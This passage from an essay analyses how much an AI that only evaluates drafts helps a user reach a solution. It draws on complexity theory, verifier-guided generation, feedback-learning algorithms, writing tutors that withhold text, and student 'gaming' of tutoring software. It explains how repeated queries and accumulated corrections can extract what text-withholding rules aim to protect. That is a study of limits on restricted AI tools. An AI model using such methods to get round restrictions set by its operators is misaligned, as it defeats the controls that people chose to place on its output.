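An evaluator that looks for mistakes in the work so far falls between the two. Its task is easier than judging whether the work can be completed, but it can miss a dead end. In the formula above, setting x to false breaks no clause by itself. Either of the first two clauses could still hold, but not both. An evaluator looking for broken clauses would accept this start, while a process verifier would reject it. Likewise, a critic who confirms that every line of a proof follows from the lines before it can't always tell whether the proof is getting closer to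 its conclusion.

In the 12-letter puzzle, only one string is acceptable, so the user can always complete a beginning that has no mistakes. The chemist's 120 tries similarly depend on each successful reaction producing a compound that the remaining steps can use. Otherwise, an evaluator that checks only whether each reaction works can lead the chemist into a dead end.

### When knowing that a solution exists doesn't help find it

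Some yes-or-no answers from an evaluator don't show the user where to search. For example, a computer can determine in polynomial time whether a whole number is composite, meaning it has factors other than 1 and itself, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding those factors on an ordinary computer.

The user can solve the problem if the evaluator instead tests whether a number has a factor within a range the user chooses. A composite number of 200 digits always has a factor of at most 100 digits, so the user can find one in about 333 questions by repeatedly halving the range.

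Bellare and Goldwasser (1991), in *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search*, show that some problems in NP probably have no search-to-decision reduction. They construct a problem for which no polynomial-time method can find solutions by asking whether solutions exist, assuming that deterministic and non-deterministic double-exponential time differ. These classes resemble P (the problems solvable in polynomial time) and NP, but they allow up to 2<sup>c·2<sup>n</sup></sup> steps for some constant c, where n is the input length. The assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, the two larger classes would be equal as well.

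This limit applies to an evaluator that can answer only the original problem's question, not to a process verifier, which by definition answers questions about the beginnings of solutions. For every problem in NP, a process verifier lets the user build a solution one symbol at a time. Bellare and Goldwasser show, under their assumption, that questions about beginnings can't always be converted into questions of the original kind.

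Every NP-complete problem has a search-to-decision reduction, but a problem doesn't need to be NP-complete to have one. Deciding whether two networks have the same structure is probably not NP-complete, yet its search version also reduces to its decision version, according to the Indian Institute of Science slides. By contrast, asking an evaluator whether a solution exists doesn't help a user find a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Every finite game has one if players may choose at random among their moves, so the evaluator would always say yes.

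### Levin's universal search

In principle, a user who has only a checker for finished solutions can find a solution without knowing how to solve the problem. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a *universal search* that runs every possible program side by side, giving shorter programs a larger share of the time. It submits each program's output to the checker and stops when one passes.

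Universal search gives a program ℓ bits long roughly 1/2<sup>ℓ</sup> of the running time. If that program would find a solution in t steps, universal search finds one in about 2<sup>ℓ</sup> × t steps, plus checking time. For any given program, 2<sup>ℓ</sup> stays the same however large the problem is. Complexity theory usually ignores such constants, and by that standard universal search is as fast as the best possible method. If P equals NP, it already finds solutions to satisfiable SAT formulas in polynomial time, even though nobody has identified the program that finds them.

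The constant makes the method useless in practice. If the shortest fast program for a problem is 100 bytes (800 bits) long, universal search may take 2<sup>800</sup>, or about 10<sup>241</sup>, times as long as that program. It also sends an enormous number of worthless drafts to the evaluator before it reaches a good one.

### Process verifiers for language models

Language models suit step-by-step judgement because they write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a generator that draws each token at random from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. The goal is a text that meets some constraint and that the generator has some chance of producing. The paper mainly counts calls to the generator, one for each token, rather than queries to the evaluator.

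In its simplest comparison, the target is a string of D zeros, and the generator writes zeros and ones with equal probability. *Rejection sampling* writes a whole string, submits it, and starts again if the evaluator rejects it. This takes D × 2<sup>D</sup> calls on average. *Tokenwise rejection sampling* submits the text after every token and redraws only the last token if a process verifier rejects it, which takes 2D calls. For 20 digits, the first method takes about 21 million calls and the second takes 40. A user who tries every possible token in turn, as in the letter puzzle, needs at most D times as many queries as there are tokens in the vocabulary.

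Botta and colleagues also prove that generation can be hard without a process verifier even when finished texts are easy to check. Their proof uses the *knapsack problem*, in which the user must choose whole numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. Checking a selection takes only addition, but finding one that works is NP-hard. A process verifier makes the search easy by reporting after each choice whether the remaining numbers can still complete the total. But this requires the verifier to solve a knapsack problem, so the evaluator does the hard computation instead of the user.

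In another of their theorems, the difficulty comes from the generator. The text must contain an even number of ones, but the generator can produce such a text only after one secret sequence of D − 1 digits, and the number of calls needed to find that sequence grows exponentially with D. A process verifier for the even-number rule would not help, because any unfinished sequence can still be completed with an even number of ones. The user would need to know what the generator can write, which the rule doesn't reveal. This obstacle matters only when the draft has to come from the generator, since a user writing by hand could submit all zeros.

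Real process verifiers make mistakes, and errors accumulate over a long draft. Suppose the verifier in the twelve-step synthesis accepts every right step but also one in every hundred wrong steps. At each step, the chemist has about an 8 per cent chance of accepting a wrong guess before finding the right one, so only about 36 per cent of attempts would complete all twelve steps without an error. After an error, however, the verifier rejects almost everything that follows, which strongly suggests that the chemist should go back.

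Botta and colleagues build this into a method called *tokenwise rejection sampling with backtracking*. When the verifier rejects the text so far, the program erases the last B tokens, replaces them with the generator's most likely tokens, and continues. It can do this at most Q times. Erasing several tokens helps because the generator tends to make mistakes after unusual text, so the cause may lie a few tokens before the error.

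The researchers first tested the method on sequences of 32 brackets of two types, in which every bracket had to close in the right order. They trained a small language model on such sequences, then trained a very simple verifier, with only 1,024 adjustable weights, to spot the model's errors. On beginnings where the model had previously gone wrong, ordinary sampling completed 33.1 per cent of the sequences correctly. Allowing up to four backtracks of six tokens each raised this to 92.1 per cent. On 10,000 new, unusual beginnings, up to four backtracks of four tokens reduced the average number of errors from 240 to 179. When the model sampled more freely, the average fell from 462 to 200.

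The gain was smaller on a more realistic task. CodeLlama, a language model for programming, had to write 800 test cases for a simple Python function that adds an item to a list. The table shows the percentage of requested cases that were both correct and distinct, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Distinct correct test cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 66.0% | 4.2 |
| Backtracking at random | 66.3% | 2.7 |
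| Best of two candidates for each line | 68.4% | 3.8 |
| Backtracking with the trained verifier | 71.4% | 1.1 |
| Backtracking with a rule-based, correct verifier | 71.9% | 2.2 |

The trained verifier beat ordinary sampling by 5.4 percentage points, only slightly more than the standard error of the ordinary sampling result, so five runs don't firmly establish the advantage. The rule-based verifier did hardly any better than the trained one. Botta and colleagues conjecture that CodeLlama itself had become the limiting factor, since rejecting bad lines can't make the model write good ones.

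The trained verifiers in these experiments also had an advantage that an outside evaluator wouldn't have, because they read the generator's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text) and not just the text. The results therefore show that a model's internal state can contain a useful signal of its own errors that takes little compute to read, but not how well a separate evaluation-only AI could judge another system's unfinished drafts.

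### What complexity theory says about checking and finding

P versus NP is the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In late 2026, AI systems settled two related questions. One answer made finding solutions look easier than expected, and the other made it look harder.

The first was the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, about 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three variables in each clause. Under the hypothesis, there is a constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm that an internal Claude model found on October 16, with no human input. OpenAI independently refuted the hypothesis with another algorithm, which takes 2<sup>O(n log log n / √log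 n)</sup> steps, apart from a polynomial factor, according to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). That exponent grows more slowly than n, so for every fixed c greater than zero, the algorithm takes fewer than 2<sup>cn</sup> steps on large enough formulas.

The number of steps still grows much faster than any polynomial, so the refutation narrows the gap between checking and finding but doesn't close it. It also doesn't extend to all of NP. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Many results used the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard. Those results have lost their support, though the problems may still be hard.

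The algorithm also doesn't help anyone solve a formula today. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, so no computer could store a formula large enough for the algorithm to improve on exhaustive search. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the best practical SAT programs.

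The other question was an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this means computing the *permanent*, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, requires more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson writes that his confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and rose to 96 per cent after the proof that VP ≠ VNP.

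A proof that P ≠ NP would not make an evaluation-only restriction safe. It would mean that every method for an NP-complete problem is slow on some cases, but a user needs to solve only their own case. Fortnow observes in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that people now rarely encounter an unsolvable case of such problems unless they go looking for one.

A proof that P = NP would help only some users. A fast SAT algorithm needs a formula as input, so it is useful to someone who can write down exactly what makes a draft acceptable. A user who can only submit finished drafts to an AI and read "pass" or "fail" has no formula to give the algorithm. That user would need about 2<sup>n</sup>/2 queries on average to find one hidden string of n zeros and ones, whether or not P equals NP.

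## What written criticism gives away

Unlike a bare verdict, written criticism often reveals part of what makes a draft acceptable. If a critic objects that a grant proposal's budget doesn't match its staffing plan, the applicant learns of a fault in the current draft and a condition every later draft has to meet. A critic can also point out where a fault is or how to fix it, and each kind of comment shortens the search by a different amount.

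In the 12-letter puzzle, suppose the evaluator marks every letter of a draft right or wrong. The user submits AAAAAAAAAAAA, keeps the As that are right, changes the other letters to B, and continues through the alphabet. If the string is LABORATORIES, the first draft finds both As and the twentieth completes the string by adding the T. No string takes more than 26 drafts, because each draft tests a letter in every unsolved position at once. When the evaluator reported only the number of right letters, the simple letter-by-letter search took up to 290 drafts.

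If the evaluator instead corrects the first wrong letter in each draft, the user needs at most 13 drafts. Each of the first 12 brings at most one correction, and the 13th is correct. This limit does not depend on the size of the alphabet. With 5,000 possible symbols in each position, marking every symbol could take 5,000 drafts, but correcting the first error would still take at most 13.

### Learning from comments when the score is hidden

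Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) turn such comparisons into a general theory in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In each round, an agent (a user, or a program working for one) submits a draft and receives a comment. Each draft also has a *reward* between 0 and 1 that measures its quality, but the agent never sees this number. The measure of the agent's performance is its *regret*, the total reward it loses by not submitting the best draft every round.

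The agent reasons about *hypotheses*, which are descriptions complete enough to determine how good each draft is and what comments it would receive. In the letter puzzle, a hypothesis is a candidate for the hidden string together with the evaluator's marking rule. For a film recommendation service, it might describe a customer's taste.

To learn from a comment, the agent needs a *hypothesis verifier*, which checks whether a hypothesis is consistent with the comment. It returns 0 if the two agree and a penalty of up to 1 if they don't. Xu and colleagues compare it to a unit test, which can expose a mistake in a program but can't prove the program correct. In their example, a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the agent bets on heads. If the reply is "match", the probability can't be 0, but it could still be 0.1 or 0.5. A further comment that the coin favours tails would rule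 out 0.5, leaving only 0.1.

The theory rests on three assumptions:

- The true hypothesis is among those the agent considers, and the agent can work out from any hypothesis how good a draft would be.
- The agent can check hypotheses against comments.
- The feedback is *unbiased*, meaning that no false hypothesis fits the comments better on average than the true one.

The last assumption can hold if the critic makes occasional mistakes, but not if its mistakes are systematic. A critic that consistently praised padding would violate it, because its comments would fit a false account of good writing better than the true one.

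The difficulty of a problem then depends on its *transfer eluder dimension*. A draft in a sequence counts as "new" if two hypotheses can both fit the feedback on all the earlier drafts and still disagree substantially about how good this one is. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every draft is new. Informative feedback keeps it small, while random feedback makes it infinite.

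Xu and colleagues calculate the dimension for a solution with L steps and s options for each step (the paper writes s as |S|). The reward is 1 for the only correct sequence of steps and 0 for any other. In the table, O(L) means at most some fixed multiple of L, and the last column applies each kind of feedback to the 12-letter string.

| Feedback | Transfer eluder dimension | Most drafts for the 12-letter string |
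|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | O(s<sup>L</sup>) | 9.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Place of the first error | O(sL) | 301 |
| Correction of the first error | O(L) | 13 |
| The whole solution | O(1) | 2 |

With only a verdict on the whole solution, the agent again has to try every sequence. If the evaluator points out the first error, the agent can guess one step at a time, as it can with a process verifier. The maximum is then 301 drafts instead of 300 because it includes submitting the finished string. If the evaluator corrects the error, the agent doesn't have to guess, so the maximum no longer depends on s. If the evaluator gives the solution, the agent needs one draft to prompt the answer and another to submit it.

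Marking every step can be even more informative than correcting the first error if each step has only two options. In a string of zeros and ones, a 0 marked wrong must be a 1, so the marks on any draft reveal the whole string. Xu and colleagues show that the dimension is 1 for such strings of any length, whereas learning from the reward alone takes exponential time. When each step can be any of 26 letters, marking one wrong rules out only that letter.

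They also prove that, by this measure, comments can't make learning harder if they distinguish hypotheses at least as well as the reward would. In that case, an agent could always extract a score from each comment and ignore the rest.

A large dimension, however, doesn't show that a problem is hard. Xu and colleagues give the example of an evaluator that states the best draft but reveals nothing about how good the others are. If the other rewards could be anything, the dimension is infinite, yet the user only has to copy the answer. The theory therefore offers guarantees to someone trying to learn from an evaluator but none to someone trying to stop them. Also, no one can directly estimate the dimension when the learner is a language model.

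### HELiX and the automation of revision

Xu and colleagues also give an algorithm, HELiX, for choosing the next draft:

1. Discard the hypotheses that fit the comments so far too poorly.
2. If one draft is best under every remaining hypothesis, submit it.
3. Otherwise, find the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and submit the draft it recommends.

Under the three assumptions, the average regret over T drafts shrinks at least as fast as 1/T<sup>1/4</sup>, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving this bound therefore takes 16 times as many drafts, or four times as many if the verifier's penalty is a squared error.

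No program can list every hypothesis about a real task, so the practical version of HELiX uses a language model to generate a few. In the experiments, the model wrote three explanations of what it had seen and proposed the best move for each. It then scored every move under every explanation. If one move scored highest under all three, HELiX chose it. Otherwise, it chose the move with the highest single score.

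The researchers tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on two games. In Battleship, the model had 20 shots to find and sink three hidden ships, and feedback after each shot showed whether it had hit a ship and which one. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover the safe squares of a grid without hitting a mine. HELiX earned more reward in both games than the same model reasoning to a single move each turn, with a large margin in Minesweeper. HELiX did worse without its second step, the check for agreement.

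HELiX used 4.0 times as many tokens as the simpler method in Battleship and 3.7 times as many in Minesweeper, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. The games also provide unusually good feedback, since a report that a shot hit a ship is true. The researchers checked ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's candidates at about 96 per cent of the steps. A critic's opinion of a grant proposal leaves much more room for misunderstanding. Still, the experiments show that an unrestricted model can read the comments and decide what to try next, so a user doesn't have to interpret them.

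### Working out the evaluator's requirements

A comment is especially useful to a searcher when it names a requirement. A customer who rejects a film by saying "I wanted something from the 90s" has ruled out films from every other decade. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) studies a search that collects such requirements until it can produce drafts that meet them all.

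Their algorithm, TRACE, assumes that the evaluator has K hidden requirements and that all of them appear on a known list of H candidates. It begins with no accepted requirements and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a candidate from the list and add it provisionally to the accepted requirements.
2. Generate drafts that meet the enlarged set, and submit them one at a time.
3. If a comment contradicts the set, reject the candidate. If a fixed number of drafts produce no contradiction, accept it permanently.

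Each accepted requirement leads to a smaller set of possible drafts, and the alternatives form the branches of a tree.

TRACE can use comments in two ways. The *falsification* version checks only whether a comment contradicts the requirements being tested, and it picks candidates from the list at random. The *identification* version also looks for requirements named in the comments and tests those first. For example, if TRACE is testing "made in the 1980s", the comment "I wanted something from the 90s" refutes that candidate and suggests a better one. The comment "I wanted a comedy" doesn't refute the candidate, but it reveals a requirement still missing from the set.

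Li and colleagues prove that the number of candidates the falsification version must test grows roughly in proportion to H. For the identification version, the number grows in proportion to K/p, where p is the minimum chance that an informative comment reveals a missing requirement, so a longer list of candidates doesn't require more tests. The second guarantee needs strong conditions, though. Every requirement the program extracts must be genuine, and every false candidate must exclude all of the best drafts.

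A version of Mastermind with three positions shows the difference. The colour in each position is one requirement, so K is 3. Adding colours lengthens the list. The evaluator either only lets the program detect contradictions or also names a violated requirement.

| Candidates on the list | Success, falsification | Candidates tested | Success, identification | Candidates tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
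| 9 | 100% | 9.1 | 100% | 3.9 |
| 30 | 98% | 29.4 | 100% | 6.8 |
| 60 | 74% | 50.8 | 99% | 18.1 |

The researchers also ran a film-recommendation task in which the program had to return a list meeting all of a simulated customer's requirements. The identification version succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts when limited to 20 lists and 86 per cent when limited to 60. The best method that prompted a language model with the same information reached 42 and 48 per cent, respectively. Producing 20 or 60 lists and letting a perfect judge choose among them succeeded in 17 and 21 per cent of attempts. When TRACE tested each candidate only once, it succeeded in 65 per cent of attempts, after an average of 4.4 comments. The prompting methods used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and a stronger one might narrow the gap.

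TRACE treats a named requirement as a suggestion to test, which protects it from misleading comments. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the requirements in the comments with false ones, TRACE still succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a program that immediately accepted every named requirement. This protection depends on recognising contradictions reliably. When the researchers used a language model instead of a set of rules to recognise them, the share of runs in which the falsification version found an acceptable list fell from 57 to 21 per cent.

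Finding the requirements doesn't guarantee an acceptable draft. In a travel-planning task with 50 requests, TRACE found all the requirements on its list for 84 per cent of requests when Qwen3-4B wrote the plans and for 86 per cent when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. But only 16 per cent of Qwen's final plans passed every check, compared with 90 per cent of DeepSeek's. The comments revealed about as much in both cases, and most of the difference came from how well each model could use them.

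### Where criticism becomes generation

In the letter puzzle, measuring how much information the evaluator supplies does not separate criticism from generation. A user who starts with no knowledge of the string must get all 56.4 bits from the evaluator. An evaluator that states the string supplies them in one answer, one that corrects letters takes about 12 answers, and one that says yes or no to beginnings may need 300. All three end up supplying the whole string, although the last never writes a letter.

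A real author already knows a great deal, so the evaluator contributes a smaller share of the result. The amount of work a comment leaves for the author then matters most. Suppose a critic tells an applicant that a sample of 16 is too small to detect the expected effect. The applicant still has to work out how large a sample would be enough. If the critic says the sample should be 60, the applicant only has to copy that number.

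But a ban on corrections doesn't necessarily reduce what the user learns. The explanation about detecting an effect applies to every experiment in the proposal, while the number 60 fixes only one. TRACE uses the same property when a single named requirement eliminates thousands of drafts. A rule against supplying text therefore protects the author's role in writing the text much more than it protects the evaluator's knowledge.

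The form of a comment also doesn't reliably show whether it contains a correction. "Have you considered a sample of 60?" is a question, but it contains the correction. A rule that looks at one answer at a time will also miss corrections that add up. In the six-step synthesis, with ten possible sets of conditions for each step, the chemist needs to submit at most 55 plans if the evaluator names the first step that fails, and at most seven if it also supplies conditions that work. Someone reviewing separately the answers that supply conditions would find only minor corrections, the longest perhaps a temperature and a solvent, even though the answers together may contain the entire recipe.

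### Writing tools that withhold text

Developers of educational software have tried to draw this line. *Prober.ai* (Bi, Wei and Zhou, 2026) describes a tool for argumentative essays that instructs its underlying model, GPT-5.6, not to rewrite the student's text, lead the student towards a specific answer, or call a passage "weak" or "unclear". In one mode, the model plays a severe academic reviewer and asks four questions, about the essay's claim, reasoning, treatment of counterarguments and scope.

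The student must answer a question in writing to unlock advice on it. A simple program first checks that the answer has at least 18 words, contains a reasoning word such as "because", and shares some vocabulary with the question. GPT-5.6 then judges whether the answer addresses the point. After two unsuccessful attempts, the program accepts ten words of apparently genuine effort and unlocks a more supportive hint. An earlier version released the advice after the student typed a single character. None of these checks can detect whether the student or another language model wrote the answer.

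Once a student unlocks the advice, Prober.ai may give up to about 130 words of concrete suggestions on each question, but not a replacement paragraph ready for submission. A student who answers all four questions can therefore collect about 500 words of suggestions, revise the essay, and submit it for four more questions. Bi and colleagues tested the software on sample essays but haven't yet run a controlled trial with students, so nobody knows how repeating this cycle affects the essays or the students.

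A similar gate can delay outright generation without preventing it. *A Socratic AI Writing Tutor That Withholds Draft Text* (del Giglio, 2026) describes a tool that questions someone writing a medical paper and offers a draft only after a second model has judged three of the writer's replies to be substantive. In the demonstration, Claude Opus 4.8 played both the trainee and the tutor, so the results show how the gate can operate but not how a hurried researcher would respond to it.

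Liu and colleagues designed Writor to supply no text for writers to copy, and it never moves on to drafting. It comments as a reader might, asks questions, and points to passages in the writer's essay that already do what it recommends. If it finds none, it offers an analogy or an example on a different topic.

Two of the 60 critical comments that the researchers audited contained usable text. Writor begins with up to five such comments, so at that rate about one full set in six would include some. Over ten full sets, the chance of at least one lapse would be about 82 per cent, if lapses are independent. Two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they illustrate how rare lapses matter more when a user can keep asking.

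Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers then reviewed Writor. They rated its approach as equal or superior to that of commercial chatbots, and those most sceptical of AI in writing endorsed it most strongly. Twenty-two tried it on a sample essay or cover letter supplied by the researchers. The review had no control group, and it measured expert opinion of the feedback, not whether students wrote better afterwards.

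Schultz evaluated StoryCoach in a business-communication course at the University of North Carolina. StoryCoach is not allowed to generate or rewrite a student's text. For each submission, it returns one strength, one opportunity for improvement and one question to reflect on. Schultz compared 57 pairs of students' drafts and found that vividness, the main measure, rose by 1.39 standard deviations. Independent readers' judgements supported this large improvement.

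It is less clear how much of the improvement came from StoryCoach. The university's notice of the study, Research for Me's *Making Business Stories More Effective with AI*, describes students who wrote a draft, received feedback and revised, but mentions no group that revised without feedback. People often improve a draft just by returning to it, especially if they know which quality the teacher wants. The study also compares only a first draft and a revision, so it can't show whether ten more rounds would have kept improving the stories or only made them more vivid.

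### Getting the right answer without learning how

Tutoring software offers a longer record of how people use repeated feedback. An *intelligent tutoring system* sets a problem, checks each step as the student enters it, and gives hints on request. The hints usually start with a general principle and become more specific, until a final *bottom-out hint* gives the step itself. A student can therefore finish an exercise by guessing at each step until the software accepts an answer, or by clicking through the hints and copying the last one. In the terms of Xu and colleagues' table, the number of guesses needed depends on the number of options, while clicking through the hints requires only one correction per step.

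Researchers call both strategies *gaming the system*. In their 2004 paper *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues measured its effects in classrooms that used mathematics tutoring software. Gaming was much more strongly associated with poor learning than any other off-task behaviour they recorded. How often students gamed the software predicted their score on a later test as strongly as their prior knowledge of the subject did. In that study and another from 2007, students who gamed the software learned only about two thirds as much as those who didn't.

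The behaviour is common. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* reports that 10 to 40 per cent of students do it at least some of the time, depending on the system. Roll, Aleven and McLaren, in *The Help Tutor*, cite a 2006 analysis in which 30 per cent of students' actions were requests for one hint after another, made too quickly for the students to read the hints. EdSurge's *When Asking for Help Hurts Learning* (2015) describes research in which taking too many hints too quickly went with poorer learning, whether the tutor estimated the student's skill at a step as high, medium or low.

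These are correlations, and a bored student might click through the hints and also learn little for unrelated reasons. Some students also click through to the final hint and learn from it. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, argue that a student may skip the vague hints to reach a complete answer and then study it like a solved problem in a textbook. They used students' response times to distinguish this from copying, and their model predicted how much students learned.

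It takes a later test without help to show whether students learned from the feedback or only used it to reach the answers, because their finished exercises are correct either way. Schultz's StoryCoach result has the same limitation as the exercises. It shows that students wrote better stories after receiving feedback, not that they would write the next one better alone. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the restriction. A teacher who forbids an AI to write essays wants students to learn, and can fail even if the AI never supplies a sentence. The chemist only needs the synthesis to work once and doesn't need to understand why it works.

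Most countermeasures in tutoring software try to change how students use feedback. Some systems detect gaming and respond through Scooter the Tutor, an animated character whose expressions change depending on whether the student appears to be gaming. Lesson design also matters; Baker's *Closing the Loop* reports that students game more in lessons whose problems lack the extra text that writers usually add to make them interesting. *Help Helps, but only so Much*, by Aleven, Roll and colleagues, describes the Help Tutor, which commented on how students asked for help as they worked. In a classroom study, students came to use hints more deliberately, but this result concerns how they sought help, not whether they learned more of the subject.

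## Where the drafts come from and how good they must be

An evaluator can pick out a good draft only if something else has written one. In the 12-letter puzzle, the user could be sure of including the right letter by trying all 26 in each position. But nobody can list all the arguments and work plans a grant proposal might contain, so the search depends on a source of drafts that sometimes gets them right.

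### The base success rate

The *base success rate*, p, is the chance that one draft from the proposal source is good before any feedback. Suppose that drafts are independent and that the evaluator passes every good draft and no bad one. A single draft fails with probability 1 − p, so N drafts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. The chance of at least one good draft is therefore

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

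Let m be the average number of drafts needed. The user always submits a first draft, which fails with probability 1 − p, and after a failure the user still needs m more drafts on average. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. This average is slightly misleading, because when p is small, 1/p drafts give only about a 63 per cent chance of success. Reaching 90 per cent takes about 2.3/p drafts.

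The user needs 1,000 drafts on average if p is 10<sup>−3</sup>, and a trillion if p is 10<sup>−12</sup>. At a tenth of a cent per draft, the first search costs a dollar and the second a billion dollars. Yet a tester who tried 100 drafts would probably see only failures in both cases, since even at 10<sup>−3</sup> the chance that all 100 fail is 90 per cent. After N failures in a row, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that p is below about 3/N.

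An average success rate can hide tasks that a model never solves. Suppose a model's success rate averages 10<sup>−3</sup> over 100 tasks. If every task has that rate, 10,000 drafts per task will almost certainly solve them all. But the average is the same if ten tasks have a rate of 10<sup>−2</sup> and the other ninety have a rate of zero, in which case no number of drafts will solve more than ten tasks.

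Real data show the same effect. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters answered 512 school mathematics questions 32 times each, and 20.9 per cent of its answers were right. If that success rate had held for every question, the model would have answered 99.9 per cent of the questions correctly at least once, but it did so for only 77.2 per cent.

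Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analyze such a mixture in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* On any single task with p above zero, the chance that every draft fails shrinks exponentially with the number of drafts. The average over tasks can shrink much more slowly, because the tasks with the smallest p come to dominate. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average failure rate after N drafts is 1/(N + 1). More generally, if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p<sup>b−1</sup>, the average failure rate falls in proportion to 1/N<sup>b</sup>. When b is 1/2, cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes a hundred times as many drafts.

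### Repeated sampling

The simplest way to use an evaluator with a program that writes drafts is *best-of-N*, which means producing N drafts and keeping the one the evaluator scores highest. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated sampling could improve the results of the models of the time. They distinguish *coverage*, the share of tasks for which at least one draft is right, from *precision*, how reliably the evaluator can find that draft. If an exact program judges the drafts, coverage is also the success rate.

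DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an openly available model, fixed 15.9 per cent of a set of real software faults with one attempt per fault and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 per cent with a single attempt. Repeated attempts could also be cheap. The DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 per cent with five attempts per fault for a total of $10.80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7 per cent with one attempt per fault for $51.

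Much weaker models gained too, though not always:

| Model | Task | Solved with one draft | Solved with 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | Mathematics problems | 0.27% | 57% |
| All eight Pythia models | Programming contests | 0% | 0% |

Brown and colleagues suggest that the Pythia models had probably seen too little code in training. Whatever the cause, an evaluator had no correct drafts to select. The 57 per cent for the tiny Pythia-160M may be too high, because the check compared only final answers, and in 10,000 tries a model may hit a short answer by luck.

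Finding the right draft was often harder than producing it. On the same kind of mathematics problems, another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, produced at least one correct draft for 82.9 per cent of problems with 100 drafts each, and for 98.4 per cent with 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues chose one answer per problem without knowing the solution, by majority vote or with a trained scoring model, the method that improved most over that range went only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent correct. The user already had correct drafts for most problems but lacked a judge good enough to find them, and an evaluation-only AI might be that judge.

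### Weak generators with strong evaluators

One way to measure what the evaluator contributes is to keep the drafts fixed and change only how an answer is chosen. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* does this with 16,384 mathematics answers. Choosing at random gives the base rate of 20.9 per cent correct, and a majority vote gives 45.5 per cent. A checker with a tenth of its verdicts reversed gives 53.1 per cent, and a perfect checker gives 77.2 per cent. No method of choosing could do better, because the pool contains no right answer to the remaining questions.

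In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as generators and as evaluators. In one comparison, GPT-4o judged 64 answers per problem from each generator without seeing the correct solution, and the researchers measured what share of the accepted answers were right. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, GPT-4o's selection cut Gemma2-27B's lead over the smaller Gemma2-9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. Over the full problem sets, selection in most cases narrowed the gaps between weak and strong generators by 30 to 50 per cent.

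Weak generators gain more partly because their mistakes are easier to spot. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 per cent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. A weak model tends to contradict itself, while a strong one may reason consistently from an early mistake. For strong generators, and for the hardest problems, GPT-4o's verdicts added ten points at most, and a much smaller evaluator did about as well.

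An evaluator's usefulness also depends on whether it is related to the generator. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. Models were least useful when judging their own answers and most useful when judging those of another model family, because they tended to accept wrong answers that resembled their own. This favours a user who gets drafts from one company's open model and verdicts from another company's restricted model.

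These experiments show that selection can bring a weak generator close to a stronger one. Most of the models are now old, however, and the problems had definite answers, so the results are weaker evidence about proposals and essays, which have no answer key.

### The generation–verification gap

An evaluator is most useful to a searcher when it judges drafts much better than the proposal source writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into a measurable quantity, the *generation–verification gap*. Let J(f) be the average quality of drafts from a generator f, and let f<sub>g</sub> stand for the drafts that remain after an evaluator g has filtered them. Then

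gap(f, g) = J(f<sub>g</sub>) − J(f)

The gap is how much filtering raises accuracy. If 40 per cent of a generator's answers are right, and 55 per cent of those that pass the filter are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. Song and colleagues measured it by drawing 128 answers to each question, having the evaluator judge each one once, discarding those that scored below a threshold, and comparing accuracy before and after. In their main experiments, the same model generated and evaluated the answers. When they varied the generator and evaluator separately, the gap grew with the size of the evaluator and shrank with the size of the generator. The same evaluator can therefore have a different gap for different users' drafts.

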